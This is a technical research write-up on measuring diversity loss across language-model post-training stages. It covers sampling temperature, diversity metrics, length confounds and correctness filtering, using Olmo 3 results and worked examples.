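It is also unclear how the post-trained checkpoints respond to temperature, since the check covers only the base model. If SFT made the model's probabilities sharper, some of the lost diversity might come back at temperature 1.0 or above. Think probably wouldn't recover all of it. Its SFT checkpoint averaged 0.120 on embedding diversity and would need about 2.7 times that to reach the base model's 0.323, whereas the change in settings moved the base model's average by only 0.045. The gap is smaller for Instruct,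 so a test at several temperatures would be more informative there.

Yun and colleagues varied the temperature for a chat model. Diversity rose with temperature both with and without the chat template, but substantially less with it, so the gap between the two formats widened. If a study gives the base model bare prompts and the later checkpoints a template, raising the temperature for all of them could make the diversity loss at SFT look larger.

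The template's effect would probably be smaller at the temperature of 0.6 used for Olmo 3 than at the 1.0 used in Yun and colleagues' main tests. A change of prompt format is therefore somewhat less likely to put DPO ahead of SFT in Instruct than the earlier estimate suggests.

### How far post-training resembles a lower temperature

If post-training only sharpened the base model's probabilities, carefully adjusting the temperature would remove most of the difference between checkpoints. The best evidence that post-training resembles sharpening comes from attempts to get the benefits of RL without training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) compares base models with versions trained on mathematics problems using GRPO, a common RL algorithm. The scores below are percentages for a single response. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a language model judge prefers a model's answer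 to one from GPT-4-turbo.

| Model | Test | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 7.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 13.4 |

On MATH500, a set of competition problems, a low temperature alone produced 67% of GRPO's improvement for the first model and 54% for the second, so much of the apparent gain from RL there did not require RL. In the last two rows, however, the low temperature and GRPO moved the score in opposite directions. Karan and Du also list the Phi model as a base model, although it had already been instruction-tuned.

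Talwar and colleagues' results suggest that post-trained models have less left to sharpen in their output distributions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.25 raised the Qwen2.5-7B base model's accuracy on MATH500 from 39.0% to 63.1%, but raised the instruction-tuned version's only from 73.1% to 75.4%. Some of the difference may reflect the base model's greater room to improve. But the base model at 0.25 was still 10 points less accurate than the instruction-tuned one at 1, so a temperature change can't account for the whole effect of post-training.

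These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show that a low temperature and RL reduce diversity in the same way. There are several reasons to think the two reduce it differently.

**Whole responses and single tokens.** Temperature sharpens one token at a time. Sharpening a model's preferences between whole responses means replacing the probability $p(y)$ of each response $y$ with

$$p_\alpha(y) = \frac{p(y)^\alpha}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^\alpha}, \qquad \alpha > 1$$

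Karan and Du prove that sampling each token at temperature $1/\alpha$ does not give this distribution. (The probabilities in their example add up to 0.90, so the example here uses different numbers.) Suppose a model replies "Yes, definitely" with probability 0.45, and "No, never" and "No, sorry" with probability 0.275 each.

| Method | "Yes, definitely" | Each "No" reply | Effective number of replies |
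|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 45% | 27.5% | 2.91 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 40% | 30% | 2.97 |
| Whole responses sharpened, $\alpha = 2$ | 57% | 21% | 2.66 |

Suppose a model's most likely reply is "Yes, definitely", but "No" is the more likely first word. Lowering the temperature, which applies to each token separately, makes "No" even more likely as the first word. "Yes, definitely" then becomes less common, and the variety of finished replies rises slightly. Sharpening the distribution over whole responses would instead make "Yes, definitely" more common and reduce variety. So even if post-training only sharpened the base model's distribution in this second way, no single temperature would generally reverse it.

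**Sharpening and reward.** Talwar and colleagues use a standard result for RL with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$. With $\pi_0$ for the starting model and $r$ for the reward, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

This equals the sharpened distribution if the reward is $\beta(\alpha-1)\log\pi_0(y)$, which is higher for responses that were already more likely before training. If the reward is instead 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, every correct response becomes more likely by the same factor. A correct method that was twice as common as another before training would still be twice as common afterwards, whereas sharpening with $\alpha = 2$ would make it four times as common. Real training may stop far from this ideal, but the formula shows that RL doesn't have to act like a lower temperature.

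When Talwar and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model to match the sharpened distribution directly, with $\alpha = 4$, its responses became far too short, because a short response has fewer token probabilities to multiply together and so tends to be more likely overall. In Karan and Du's tests, GRPO instead increased Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average response length on MATH500 from 600 tokens to 671. The use of different models may partly explain this contrast, but the contrast is hard to reconcile with the idea that RL is simply strong sharpening.

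In the Olmo 3 story-writing results, a lower temperature and post-training affected diversity differently, though Karouzos and colleagues don't discuss this. Lowering the base model's temperature reduced both embedding diversity, from 0.588 to 0.540, and EAD, a measure of varied wording based on distinct word sequences, from 0.357 to 0.234. Post-training in the Think lineage reduced embedding diversity further, from 0.540 to 0.199, but raised EAD from 0.23 to 0.80, so the final model's stories were more alike even though their wording was more varied. A lower temperature didn't produce that pattern in the base model, so post-training must have changed which stories were likely as well as how concentrated the probabilities were.

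The Pass@k results are more mixed. Karan and Du built a sampler that repeatedly rewrites the end of a response and is more likely to keep the new version if the base model assigns the whole response a higher probability. On MATH500, the sampler's Pass@k matched the base model's at large values of $k$, while GRPO's levelled off. They take this as evidence that their method avoids the loss of diversity seen in RL.

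That result may not show that RL does something worse than sharpening. Talwar and colleagues argue that samplers of this kind don't reach the sharpened distribution with a realistic amount of computation, and mostly search for likely responses instead. When they trained the instruction-tuned Qwen model to match the sharpened distribution more closely, Pass@k fell as $\alpha$ rose, though mild sharpening with $\alpha = 1.5$ improved it at large $k$. Strong sharpening can therefore reduce Pass@k much as RL does, and Karan and Du's sampler may have done well because it sharpens imperfectly. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) also points out that Pass@k measures only whether the model can still reach a correct path, not how it spreads its probability over different paths.

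Karouzos and colleagues also cite Verine and colleagues' *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) as finding that temperature can't restore diversity lost in training. The evidence suggests that changing the temperature can imitate much of RL's effect on math accuracy, but poorly approximates the effects of SFT and DPO on open-ended tasks. Researchers should still test for a temperature-like effect, because that part of a diversity loss is the easiest to reverse.

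### Settings that the software fills in

If a script leaves out a sampling setting, the value may come from the inference software or from a configuration file that the developer released with the checkpoint. If the software reads that file, the same script can run two checkpoints with different settings. For example, a base model might have no top-k limit while the file for its chat version sets one of 20. Part of the diversity loss measured at SFT would then come from the top-k limit rather than from training.

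Papers often don't give enough detail to rule out differences in sampling settings between checkpoints. Karouzos and colleagues, who used vLLM and lighteval, report no values for top-k or a repetition penalty. Nothing suggests that these settings differed between the Olmo 3 checkpoints, but a reader can't confirm that they were the same.

The length limit is also a sampling setting. Two papers tested the Qwen2.5-7B base model on MATH500 with different limits, 1,564 tokens in Talwar and colleagues and 3,072 in Karan and Du. Their accuracies almost agree at a low temperature, at 63.1% and 62.8%, but with ordinary sampling they are 39.0% and 49.8%. One possible reason is that ordinary sampling produced more long, wandering solutions, which the shorter limit cut off before the answer. A limit that mainly affects one checkpoint could distort measured diversity in the same way, because it removes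 whatever variety the rest of the response contained.

Checking for silent differences is cheap:

- Set every sampling option explicitly for each checkpoint, including those that should be off, and save the values the software actually used instead of those in the script.
- Run the same checkpoint twice, once with its own configuration file and once with the file from another checkpoint. The two diversity scores should differ only by sampling noise.
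- Report the share of responses that reached the length limit at each checkpoint.

### Choosing how to match the checkpoints

Equal settings are the usual choice, but researchers can make other things equal instead. Each policy answers a different question.

| Policy | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal settings | How do the checkpoints differ under one sampling rule? | The result may hold only for that rule |
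| Each developer's recommended settings | What variety does a typical user get? | The stage's share includes the developer's choice of settings |
| Settings tuned to equal quality or entropy | Does a stage cost variety at the same level of quality or randomness? | Some checkpoints may never reach the same level |
| A curve over many settings | Can any setting recover the lost variety? | It needs several times as many responses |

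Recommended sampling settings suit a buyer comparing finished products, but they are a poor choice for attributing diversity loss to training stages. If a developer recommends a lower temperature for the chat model than for the base model, the chat model's training will look more damaging to diversity than it was. The recalculated RL-Zero figure shows how large this effect can be, since much of the apparent 18% loss would come from sampling the base model with different settings.

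Matching on entropy directly tests whether a stage acted like a change of temperature. The researcher raises the post-trained model's temperature until its average token entropy equals the base model's, then compares the embedding diversity of the two models' finished responses. If diversity is also equal, the stage may have done little more than sharpen the probabilities. If a gap remains, the stage changed which responses the model favours. The average can hide the fact that responses all open the same way, so it helps to compare entropy at each position too.

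Matching checkpoints on quality removes an advantage that weak models have in diversity tests, where a bad answer can count as a different one. But it isn't always possible. On GSM8K, the Olmo 3 base model was right 56% of the time and the Think SFT checkpoint 92%. A lower temperature might help the base model, but it would have to gain 36 points. Raising the SFT checkpoint's temperature until it makes many more mistakes would mean testing it at a setting nobody would use.

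The result can also depend on the quality level at which the checkpoints are compared. In a hypothetical example, a researcher samples a base model and its SFT checkpoint at several temperatures and records the share of acceptable answers and the embedding diversity at each.

| Comparison | Base temperature | SFT temperature | Base diversity | SFT diversity | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal temperature (40% and 70% acceptable) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −50% |
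| Both 60% acceptable | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.22 | 0.27 | +23% |
| Both 40% acceptable | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.40 | 0.36 | −10% |

The apparent effect of SFT on diversity depends on which comparison a researcher reports. At equal temperatures, SFT appears to halve diversity. When both checkpoints are matched at 60% quality, the SFT checkpoint is more varied, and at 40% it is slightly less varied.

Plotting quality against diversity for each checkpoint shows all of these comparisons at once. If two checkpoints lie on the same curve, the stage between them only moved the model along it, and a different temperature would move it back. If the later checkpoint's curve shows less diversity at every quality level both checkpoints reach, the stage removed diversity that temperature can't restore. If the curves cross, as they do here, a single percentage for the diversity lost in that stage would be misleading.

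Full curves are feasible for models of this size. Sampling the seven base, Think and Instruct checkpoints of Olmo 3 at five temperatures would take about 4.2 million responses at the original sample sizes, or 840,000 with 100 prompts per task. A smaller test, sampling every checkpoint at 0.6 and 1.0 with top-p fixed, would show whether the ranking of stages depends on temperature. For Instruct, the average losses at SFT and DPO are fairly close, so that test should come before any claim about which stage caused more of the loss.

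## Choosing diversity measures

Diversity measures capture different properties of a set of responses, so they can disagree even when every checkpoint gets the same prompts and sampling settings. In the Olmo 3 data, embedding diversity and EAD moved in opposite directions on most tasks at five of the six Think and Instruct stages.

### What each measure counts

Suppose someone asks two models, three times each, whether to take a job offer. The first model's answers are "Yes, take the job", "Yes, accept the offer" and "No, refuse the offer". The second model's answers are "Yes, take the job", "Yes, accept the offer" and "Definitely go for it". The first set contains two opposite recommendations, while the second contains one recommendation in three wordings.

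EAD (expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams) measures varied wording. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive tokens. If a set of responses contains $T$ n-grams in total, $U$ of them distinct, and the model's vocabulary has $V$ tokens, Karouzos and colleagues use

$$\text{EAD}_n = \frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^{T}\right]}$$

and average the result over $n$ from 1 to 5. The denominator is the number of distinct items one would expect from $T$ random draws out of $V$ equally likely ones. With so few words it is almost exactly $T$. Treating words as tokens, the first set has 8 distinct words out of 12 and 8 distinct two-word sequences out of 9, and all its longer sequences are distinct. No answer has five words, so the average runs over $n$ from 1 to 4 and comes to 0.89. The second set scores 0.96.

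Embedding diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the response vectors. If the similarities in the first set are 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60, its diversity is 0.30. If those in the second set are 0.80, 0.50 and 0.50, its diversity is 0.40. These values are invented, but the pattern is plausible because "accept the offer" and "refuse the offer" share a subject, while "Definitely go for it" doesn't mention a job.

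The Vendi score starts from the same similarities. The researcher puts them in a table with one row and one column per response, divides every entry by the number of responses, and computes the table's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. These add up to 1 and behave roughly like the shares of separate groups of responses. The score is

$$VS = \exp\left(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

The Vendi score ranges from 1, if all the responses are identical, to the number of responses, if they have nothing in common. The eigenvalues for the first set are about 0.80, 0.14 and 0.06, which gives a score of 1.86. The second set scores 2.06.

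Diversity by natural language inference (NLI) uses a classifier that estimates whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. For each pair of responses, $s_{ij}$ is the probability of entailment minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both orders. With $K$ responses,

$$D_{NLI} = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} s_{ij}$$

A score of 0 means the responses all entail one another, 1 means they are neutral on balance, and a score above 1 means contradictions outweigh entailments. If the two "yes" answers in the first set have $s = 0.9$ and each "yes" and "no" pair has $s = -0.9$, the set scores 1.30. The second set scores 0.23 if its three pairs have $s$ values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7.

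| Measure | Two "yes", one "no" | Three "yes" | More varied set |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAD | 0.89 | 0.96 | Three "yes" |
| Embedding diversity | 0.30 | 0.40 | Three "yes" |
| Vendi score | 1.86 | 2.06 | Three "yes" |
| NLI diversity | 1.30 | 0.23 | Two "yes", one "no" |

Someone who wants advice would probably call the first set more varied, which only the NLI score reflects. A copywriter looking for fresh phrasing might prefer the second set.

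For code, Karouzos and colleagues also compare syntax trees. A parser turns each program into a tree whose branches stand for loops, conditions, function calls and so on, and the researcher collects all its subtrees up to a height of four. If $S_i$ and $S_j$ are the collections from two programs, the distance between them is

$$D_{AST} = 1 - \frac{|S_i \cap S_j|}{|S_i \cup S_j|}$$

Suppose three programs have 10 subtrees each. Two use a loop and share 8 subtrees, so their distance is $1 - 8/12$, or 0.33. The third uses a built-in function and shares only 2 subtrees with each of the others, so both of those distances are 0.89, and the average of all three is 0.70. Karouzos and colleagues compute this measure only for programs that pass their tests, and add an embedding score from UniXcoder, an encoder designed for code.

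### How writing habits affect the scores

All these measures are also affected by features that few people would call diversity. The table gives the likely direction of each effect, based mostly on the measures' definitions rather than on experiments. The Vendi score uses the same vectors as embedding diversity, so it has the same weaknesses.

| Habit | EAD | Embedding diversity | NLI diversity |
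|---|---|---|---|
| Longer responses | Usually falls, because common words recur | Often falls, because details average out | Moves towards 1 if later sentences don't match up |
| Loops inside a response | Falls sharply | Changes little, or rises if only some responses loop | Depends on the repeated sentence |
| The same stock opening every time | Falls a little | Falls | Falls |
| Markdown in some responses only | Small change | May rise | Moves towards 1 if headings shift the sentences |
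| Rambling off the subject | Rises | Rises | Moves towards 1 |
| Truncation | Usually rises | Gives openings more weight | Ignores the missing sentences |

Prose around the code doesn't affect syntax-tree distance if the researcher extracts the code first. Truncation can leave programs that don't parse, which Karouzos and colleagues exclude.

EAD only partly corrects for response length. For 16 stories of 900 tokens each and a vocabulary of 100,000, its denominator is only about 7% smaller than a plain count of n-grams. The formula assumes that every token is equally likely, but real text often repeats words such as "the", so EAD still tends to fall as responses get longer.

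EAD also pools the n-grams from all the responses, so a phrase repeated within one story lowers the score as much as a phrase shared by two stories. In an invented set of 15 stories of 900 tokens each, 70% of the n-grams are distinct, which gives an EAD of 0.75. If a sixteenth response repeats a single sentence until it reaches Karouzos and colleagues' limit of 32,768 tokens, the set's EAD drops to 0.26.

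Embedding scores may miss the end of a long response. Karouzos and colleagues used the encoder all-mpnet-base-v2, which by default encodes only the first 384 word pieces, or roughly 300 English words. WritingPrompts responses averaged 704 words across their 13 models, and the paper doesn't describe splitting long responses before encoding them. With the default setting, the score for a typical story would cover less than half of the text, and stories with similar openings but different endings would get nearly identical embeddings.

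The NLI score depends on how the sentences line up. The classifier works on single sentences, so Karouzos and colleagues compare each sentence of one response with the sentence in the same position in the other. If one of two otherwise identical answers begins with "Great question!", every later sentence is paired with the wrong one. The classifier would then label most pairs neutral, and the score could jump from near 0 to near 1. For fiction, even a score above 1 can mislead, because the classifier may treat a story about a pilot and a story about a knight as contradictory claims.

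### Opposite results from the same responses

The next table shows how many tasks had higher or lower diversity after each Olmo 3 stage, based on Karouzos and colleagues' published scores. Where a row adds up to less than 15, some tasks showed no change. The Instruct SFT row again compares that checkpoint with the base model.

| Stage | Embedding diversity rose | Embedding diversity fell | EAD rose | EAD fell |
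|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think SFT | 0 | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Think DPO | 3 | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| Think RL | 13 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Instruct SFT | 0 | 15 | 10 | 4 |
| Instruct DPO | 1 | 14 | 12 | 3 |
| Instruct RL | 2 | 12 | 0 | 15 |

The two measures agree only on Instruct's RL stage. Average EAD rose from 0.42 for the base model to 0.58 for both final models, a gain of about 36%. A stage-by-stage breakdown based on EAD would therefore show SFT and DPO adding diversity and RL removing a little, which is almost the reverse of the published breakdown for Think.

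Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the collapse is semantic, not lexical, meaning that the post-trained models' outputs are similar in content but varied in wording. Their clearest example is WritingPrompts, where the final Think model had a much higher EAD than the base model but much lower embedding diversity. They may be right, but a base model that often gets stuck in loops, as base models do more at low temperatures, would also have a very low EAD. Computing EAD separately for each story would help to settle this. If the base model's individual stories have low EAD, at least part of the rise in EAD comes from less repetition within stories rather than more varied wording between them.

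Think's RL stage is harder to interpret. One suggested explanation is that it standardized the surface of the answers while broadening their content, but embedding diversity could also rise if the answers became less consistent in length or layout. Four of the 13 increases in embedding diversity were also no larger than 0.002, which may be sampling noise.

In the Instruct lineage, the stage that caused the largest diversity loss depends on the measure for some tasks. DPO caused the largest loss of embedding diversity on six tasks. It also caused the largest loss of NLI diversity on three of these, XSum and the two MATH tasks, but SFT did on two others. The sixth is a code task, which has no NLI score.

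| Task and measure | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After RL | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail, embedding | 0.279 | 0.223 | 0.075 | 0.072 | DPO |
| CNN/DailyMail, NLI | 1.04 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.79 | SFT |
| TruthfulQA, embedding | 0.353 | 0.327 | 0.158 | 0.115 | DPO |
| TruthfulQA, NLI | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.90 | SFT |

On both tasks, DPO slightly increased NLI diversity. A developer who relied on the NLI scores would leave the preference pairs alone and work on the SFT data. In the Think lineage, NLI diversity rose overall on a few tasks, including Alpaca, where it went from 0.68 for the base model to 0.85 for the final one while embedding diversity fell by more than half.

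The two code measures also conflict. Among correct MBPP programs, Instruct's DPO stage raised syntax-tree distance from 0.683 to 0.777 but lowered UniXcoder diversity from 0.179 to 0.118. These changes equal 10% and 20% of the base model's scores, respectively. On HumanEval, syntax-tree distance likewise rose from 0.591 to 0.674, while UniXcoder diversity fell from 0.167 to 0.113. This may be because DPO led the model to vary its intermediate variables and input checks more while using fewer distinct approaches, but confirming that would require reading the programs.

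### Why the Vendi score doesn't confirm the embedding result

In the published averages, the Vendi score fell along with embedding diversity, from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the final models. Both scores come from the same similarity matrix, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. If the encoder places two different stories too close together, both scores will be too low. Karouzos and colleagues point this out.

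The Vendi score can still add information about how the responses are grouped. For example, if 16 responses form two groups of eight, identical within each group and completely dissimilar between groups, their embedding diversity is 0.53 and their Vendi score is 2. If all pairs were equally dissimilar and the embedding diversity were still 0.53, the Vendi score would be 7.7.

Alpaca may be a real case of such grouping. Between the base and final Think models, embedding diversity fell from 0.319 to 0.146, but the Vendi score fell only from 2.2 to 2.0. On TL;DR, the base model's embedding diversity was only slightly higher, at 0.353, but its Vendi score was 4.2. The base model's answers to Alpaca requests may therefore fall into a few tight groups that are far apart, such as real answers and fragments. Its low NLI score on Alpaca also fits this, since near-identical answers entail one another.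 Reading a few dozen sets of answers would show what the groups are.

To test a result from embeddings, a researcher needs a measure with a different source of error, such as a second encoder or labels from human readers.

### Testing for length effects

Karouzos and colleagues say that output length doesn't explain how their models rank by diversity. As evidence, they give a table of average length and embedding diversity for each task. GSM8K and TruthfulQA responses, for example, average 137 and 142 words but have embedding diversities of 0.128 and 0.262.

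This comparison shows that length doesn't explain the differences between tasks. It can't show whether length explains the differences between checkpoints, because each figure is an average over all 13 models, which would hide a change in length caused by SFT. Seven of the 13 are the base model and the RL-Zero models, so the averages are a poor guide to response length in Think or Instruct. A better test would list the average length for each checkpoint on each task, then compare the checkpoints again on responses of similar length.

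*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib and colleagues, 2024) shows how strongly diversity scores can depend on text length. They had six instruction-tuned models summarize 500 news articles from each of two datasets, then scored the summaries for diversity. Scores based on the ratio of distinct to total words correlated strongly with length. Scores based on similarity between pairs of texts correlated moderately, and Self-BLEU, which counts wording shared between texts, correlated only weakly.

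They also tried the compression ratio, which is the combined size of all the summaries divided by their size after file compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a higher ratio means less diversity. The table gives the ratios for CNN/DailyMail before and after they cut each summary to the length of the shortest one for the same article.

| Model | Average words | Ratio, full summaries | Ratio, equal lengths |
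|---|---|---|---|
| StableLM | 133 | 2.72 | 2.39 |
| Mistral | 115 | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| Llama-2 | 107 | 2.54 | 2.96 |
| StableBeluga | 91 | 2.45 | 2.29 |
| Flan-T5 | 64 | 2.45 | 2.29 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 2.36 | 2.29 |

StableLM wrote the longest summaries and, without a control for length, looked the most repetitive. At equal lengths, Llama-2 was much more repetitive than any other model, and most of the gap between StableLM and GPT-4 disappeared.

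Only Llama-2's ratio rose, probably because its summaries often began with the same words and truncation keeps only the openings. If so, the truncated score largely measures a stock phrase. Removing such phrases before truncating the responses would fix this.

Shaib and colleagues describe truncation as a crude control. It hides repetition near the end of long texts, and adding a model with shorter outputs means recomputing every score. Their scores compare summaries of different articles, so they are closer to across-prompt diversity than to the within-prompt diversity used in most stage-by-stage accounts of diversity loss. Length would also confound within-prompt scores, but the size of the effect may differ.

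Another dataset contains texts that people wrote alone or with one of two language models. The average lengths of the three groups were within five words of one another, and the texts people wrote alone were the most diverse by all the measures.

### Agreement with human judgment

A measure unaffected by length can still fail to match what people mean by variety. Tevet and Berant (2020), in *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation*, tested this with sets of responses whose diversity they controlled. Each crowdworker wrote five replies to a prompt, making their content as different as possible, then chose one reply and rephrased it five times without changing its meaning. A good measure of content diversity should score the first set higher than the second.

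They collected 200 sets for each of three tasks. The table gives the share of sets that each measure classified correctly with its best cut-off. Guessing would get 50%. Distinct-n is the measure that EAD adjusts for length, and Sentence-BERT is a form of embedding diversity.

| Measure | Story endings | Replies to Reddit comments | Completions of three-word prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-n | 77% | 67% | 68% |
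| Sentence-BERT | 90% | 79% | 81% |
| Ratings by other crowdworkers | 95% | 81% | 89% |

Embedding-based measures came much closer to human judgment than measures of varied wording did, though people were still better at judging content diversity. In a harder collection of sets, chosen so that wording could not be used to judge content diversity, human ratings of the Reddit replies had a correlation of 0.7 with content diversity, compared with 0.6 for the best automatic measure.

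The ranking of the measures changed when Tevet and Berant varied the sampling temperature instead. Distinct-n then correlated with temperature at 0.76 to 0.91, depending on the task, and did better than Sentence-BERT and the human raters. They concluded that temperature mostly changes the form of a text, not its meaning. A measure that responds strongly to temperature may therefore measure diversity of content poorly.

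These results are the best argument for using embeddings to measure diversity loss at each training stage, and Yun and colleagues cite them as the reason for their choice of measure. But the results come from sets of five short replies written by people. A comparison of training stages may involve 16 machine-written answers of several hundred words, with headings, stock phrases and occasional text that repeats in a loop. 90% accuracy on one-sentence story endings is weak evidence of how well embeddings would work on such answers. The test also didn't include the Vendi score or the NLI measure.

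More recent work doesn't close this gap. Shaib and colleagues chose their recommended scores partly because the scores overlap little with one another, and they collected no human judgments. Their software now includes newer options such as QUDsim (2025), which compares texts by their discourse instead of their wording. Replacing human raters with a language model also has problems, and Karouzos and colleagues cite *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2026) for the limitations of such judges on creative writing.

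Tevet and Berant also tested ways to have people rate diversity. Rating a whole set worked better than rating the similarity of each pair and cost a third as much. Raters struggled with more than 10 responses at a time. They also gave low diversity ratings to varied sets of bad answers, so the researchers had them rate the quality of one response first, then told them to ignore quality when rating diversity. Results became stable at about 200 sets with 10 ratings each.

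### When one answer contains several

All the measures so far treat a response as a single item. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that this can make alignment look more harmful than it is, because one longer answer from an aligned model can combine what several base model answers say separately. Overton pluralism means that an answer covers the range of reasonable positions. Diversity between responses falls, but a reader of any single response may learn more.

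One prompt for analysing responses asks a language model to label each response to a yes-or-no question as "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The "both" label records that a response contains two positions, which a distance between embeddings can't show. Another prompt asks for a summary of two or three sentences, without direct quotes, that is detailed enough for someone to write a similar answer from it. Comparing these summaries instead of the full responses removes much of the effect of length and style.

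A base model asked whether to ban cars from city centres might argue for a ban in 50% of its responses, argue against one in 37.5% and go off topic in the rest. An aligned model might give both sides in every response. The table gives the chance that a reader sees both positions.

| Responses read | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | 38% | 100% |
| 4 | 79% | 100% |
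| 16 | Over 99% | 100% |

The base model is more diverse when measured by the variety of labels, because the aligned model always gets the same label. The aligned model has better coverage for anyone who reads only a few responses, but neither model has an advantage after 16 responses.

The argument has limits. A story can't contain 16 alternative plots the way an essay can contain two positions. Someone using a model to simulate survey answers needs separate "yes" and "no" responses in realistic proportions, so a model that answers "both" every time would fail. An aligned model might also give the same two arguments in every response and never mention a third that the base model sometimes raises.

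To separate these cases, a researcher can list the distinct points in each response and in all 16 together. If one aligned response contains as many points as several base responses, and the full sets contain equally many, alignment has mostly rearranged the information. If the aligned set contains fewer relevant points in total, some content has disappeared. This test needs the full responses, because cutting them to equal length would remove much of the extra material that the argument depends on. It's best to report results for both the full and the shortened responses.

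Labelling the stance of each response would also help with PRISM, the set of contested questions, by showing whether the model still takes different sides. Think's embedding diversity there fell by 78%, but its NLI score fell only from 1.09 to 1.04. Karouzos and colleagues say they can't tell whether the remaining contradictions reflect real differences of opinion or incoherence.

### Variety that suits the task

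The differences a diversity measure should count depend on what the answers are for. Karouzos and colleagues cite *LLM Output Homogenization Is Task Dependent* (Jain and colleagues, 2025) for the point that current methods can't preserve diversity only where it is useful. A single score for all tasks has a similar weakness, because it counts a reworded proof as much as a story with a new plot.

| Task | Counts as different | Doesn't count | Suitable measure |
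|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Another method | The same steps in other words | Labels for the method |
| Code | Another algorithm | Renamed variables | Labels for the algorithm, with syntax trees as a check |
| Contested questions | Another stance or argument | A different tone | Stance labels and a count of arguments |
| Stories | Another plot, setting or character | Synonyms | Plot summaries, then embeddings |
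| Recommendations | Another title or place | Another description of the same title | Entropy of the extracted names |
| Advertising copy | Another phrasing | Another font or layout | EAD at equal length |

Yun and colleagues took this approach for their news and recommendation tasks. They measured structural variety separately, by how much the responses varied in length, number of sentences and share of content words. This prevents a change in layout from being mistaken for a change in content.

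Measures that count labels can understate diversity if the categories are too broad. For example, 16 news items about 16 different discoveries would score zero if they were all labelled "science". Categories that are too narrow exaggerate diversity. The labelling model may also make more mistakes on a base model's untidy text than on a chat model's answers. A researcher should settle on the categories before looking at the results and hide from the labeller which checkpoint produced each response.

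### A procedure for choosing and checking measures

The following steps are enough for most comparisons between stages.

1. Write down what counts as a different answer for each task, with two or three examples of pairs that do and don't count, before scoring any checkpoint.
2. Record the length of the responses, the share that repeat themselves and the share with markdown, for every combination of checkpoint and task.
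3. Remove stock openings, closing offers of help and markdown symbols. Then score the full responses and a version cut to equal length. If the ranking of stages changes, length is part of the explanation.
4. Use at least one measure from each of three groups: wording, such as EAD; embeddings; and labels or human ratings. A Vendi score from the same embeddings doesn't count as another group.
5. Check how much of each response the encoder reads. For long responses, embed short summaries or sections instead, and repeat the calculation with a second encoder.
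6. Score two separate samples of responses from the same checkpoint. Differences between stages that are no larger than the difference between these samples are probably noise.
7. Have people rate some sets without knowing which checkpoint wrote them. Even 20 prompts per checkpoint can reveal loops, fragments or a stock phrase that dominates the scores.
8. Report the result for every measure, including those that disagree, and name the measure in the claim.

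For Instruct on MBPP, the last step would produce a sentence such as "DPO made correct programs more varied in structure and less varied by code embeddings". This is less tidy than "DPO reduced diversity", but it gives a developer something specific to look for in the programs.

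## Separating lost variety from removed errors

A broken program differs from a working one, and programs broken in different ways usually differ from each other. Diversity measures count these differences unless the researcher first removes the incorrect answers. Without this step, a post-training stage that only teaches a model to make fewer mistakes will appear to reduce diversity.

Suppose a model writes 16 programs for one task and four of them work. Only six of the 120 pairs contain two working programs. If working programs are 0.10 apart on average, and any pair with a broken program is 0.50 apart, embedding diversity is 0.48. After a training stage, 15 of the 16 programs work, and the distances stay the same. Embedding diversity falls 69% to 0.15, even though the working programs are as varied as before.

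Errors can also reduce measured variety if most attempts repeat the same mistake. So researchers have to measure how errors affect variety on each task, and can't assume that errors always increase it or always reduce it.

### Diversity among correct answers

Karouzos and colleagues did this for tasks with answers that a program can check. $D_a$ is the within-prompt embedding diversity of all 16 responses, and $D_c$ is the same score for the correct responses alone. If $C_i$ is the set of correct responses to prompt $i$, $P$ is the set of prompts with at least two of them, and $D$ is embedding diversity, then

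$$D_c = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i \in P} D(C_i)$$

The share of a drop that persists among correct answers is then

$$r = \frac{D_c^{\text{base}} - D_c^{\text{final}}}{D_a^{\text{base}} - D_a^{\text{final}}}$$

On HumanEval, $D_a$ fell by 0.318 between the base model and the final Instruct model, but $D_c$ fell by only 0.032, so about a tenth of the drop persisted. The table gives the same calculation for all six tasks, alongside the shares given in the paper's text.

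| Task | $D_a$, base to final Instruct | $D_c$, base to final Instruct | Share that persists | Share in the paper's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | Under 10% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% for mathematics |
| MBPP | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% for mathematics |
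| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% for mathematics |
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83.4% |

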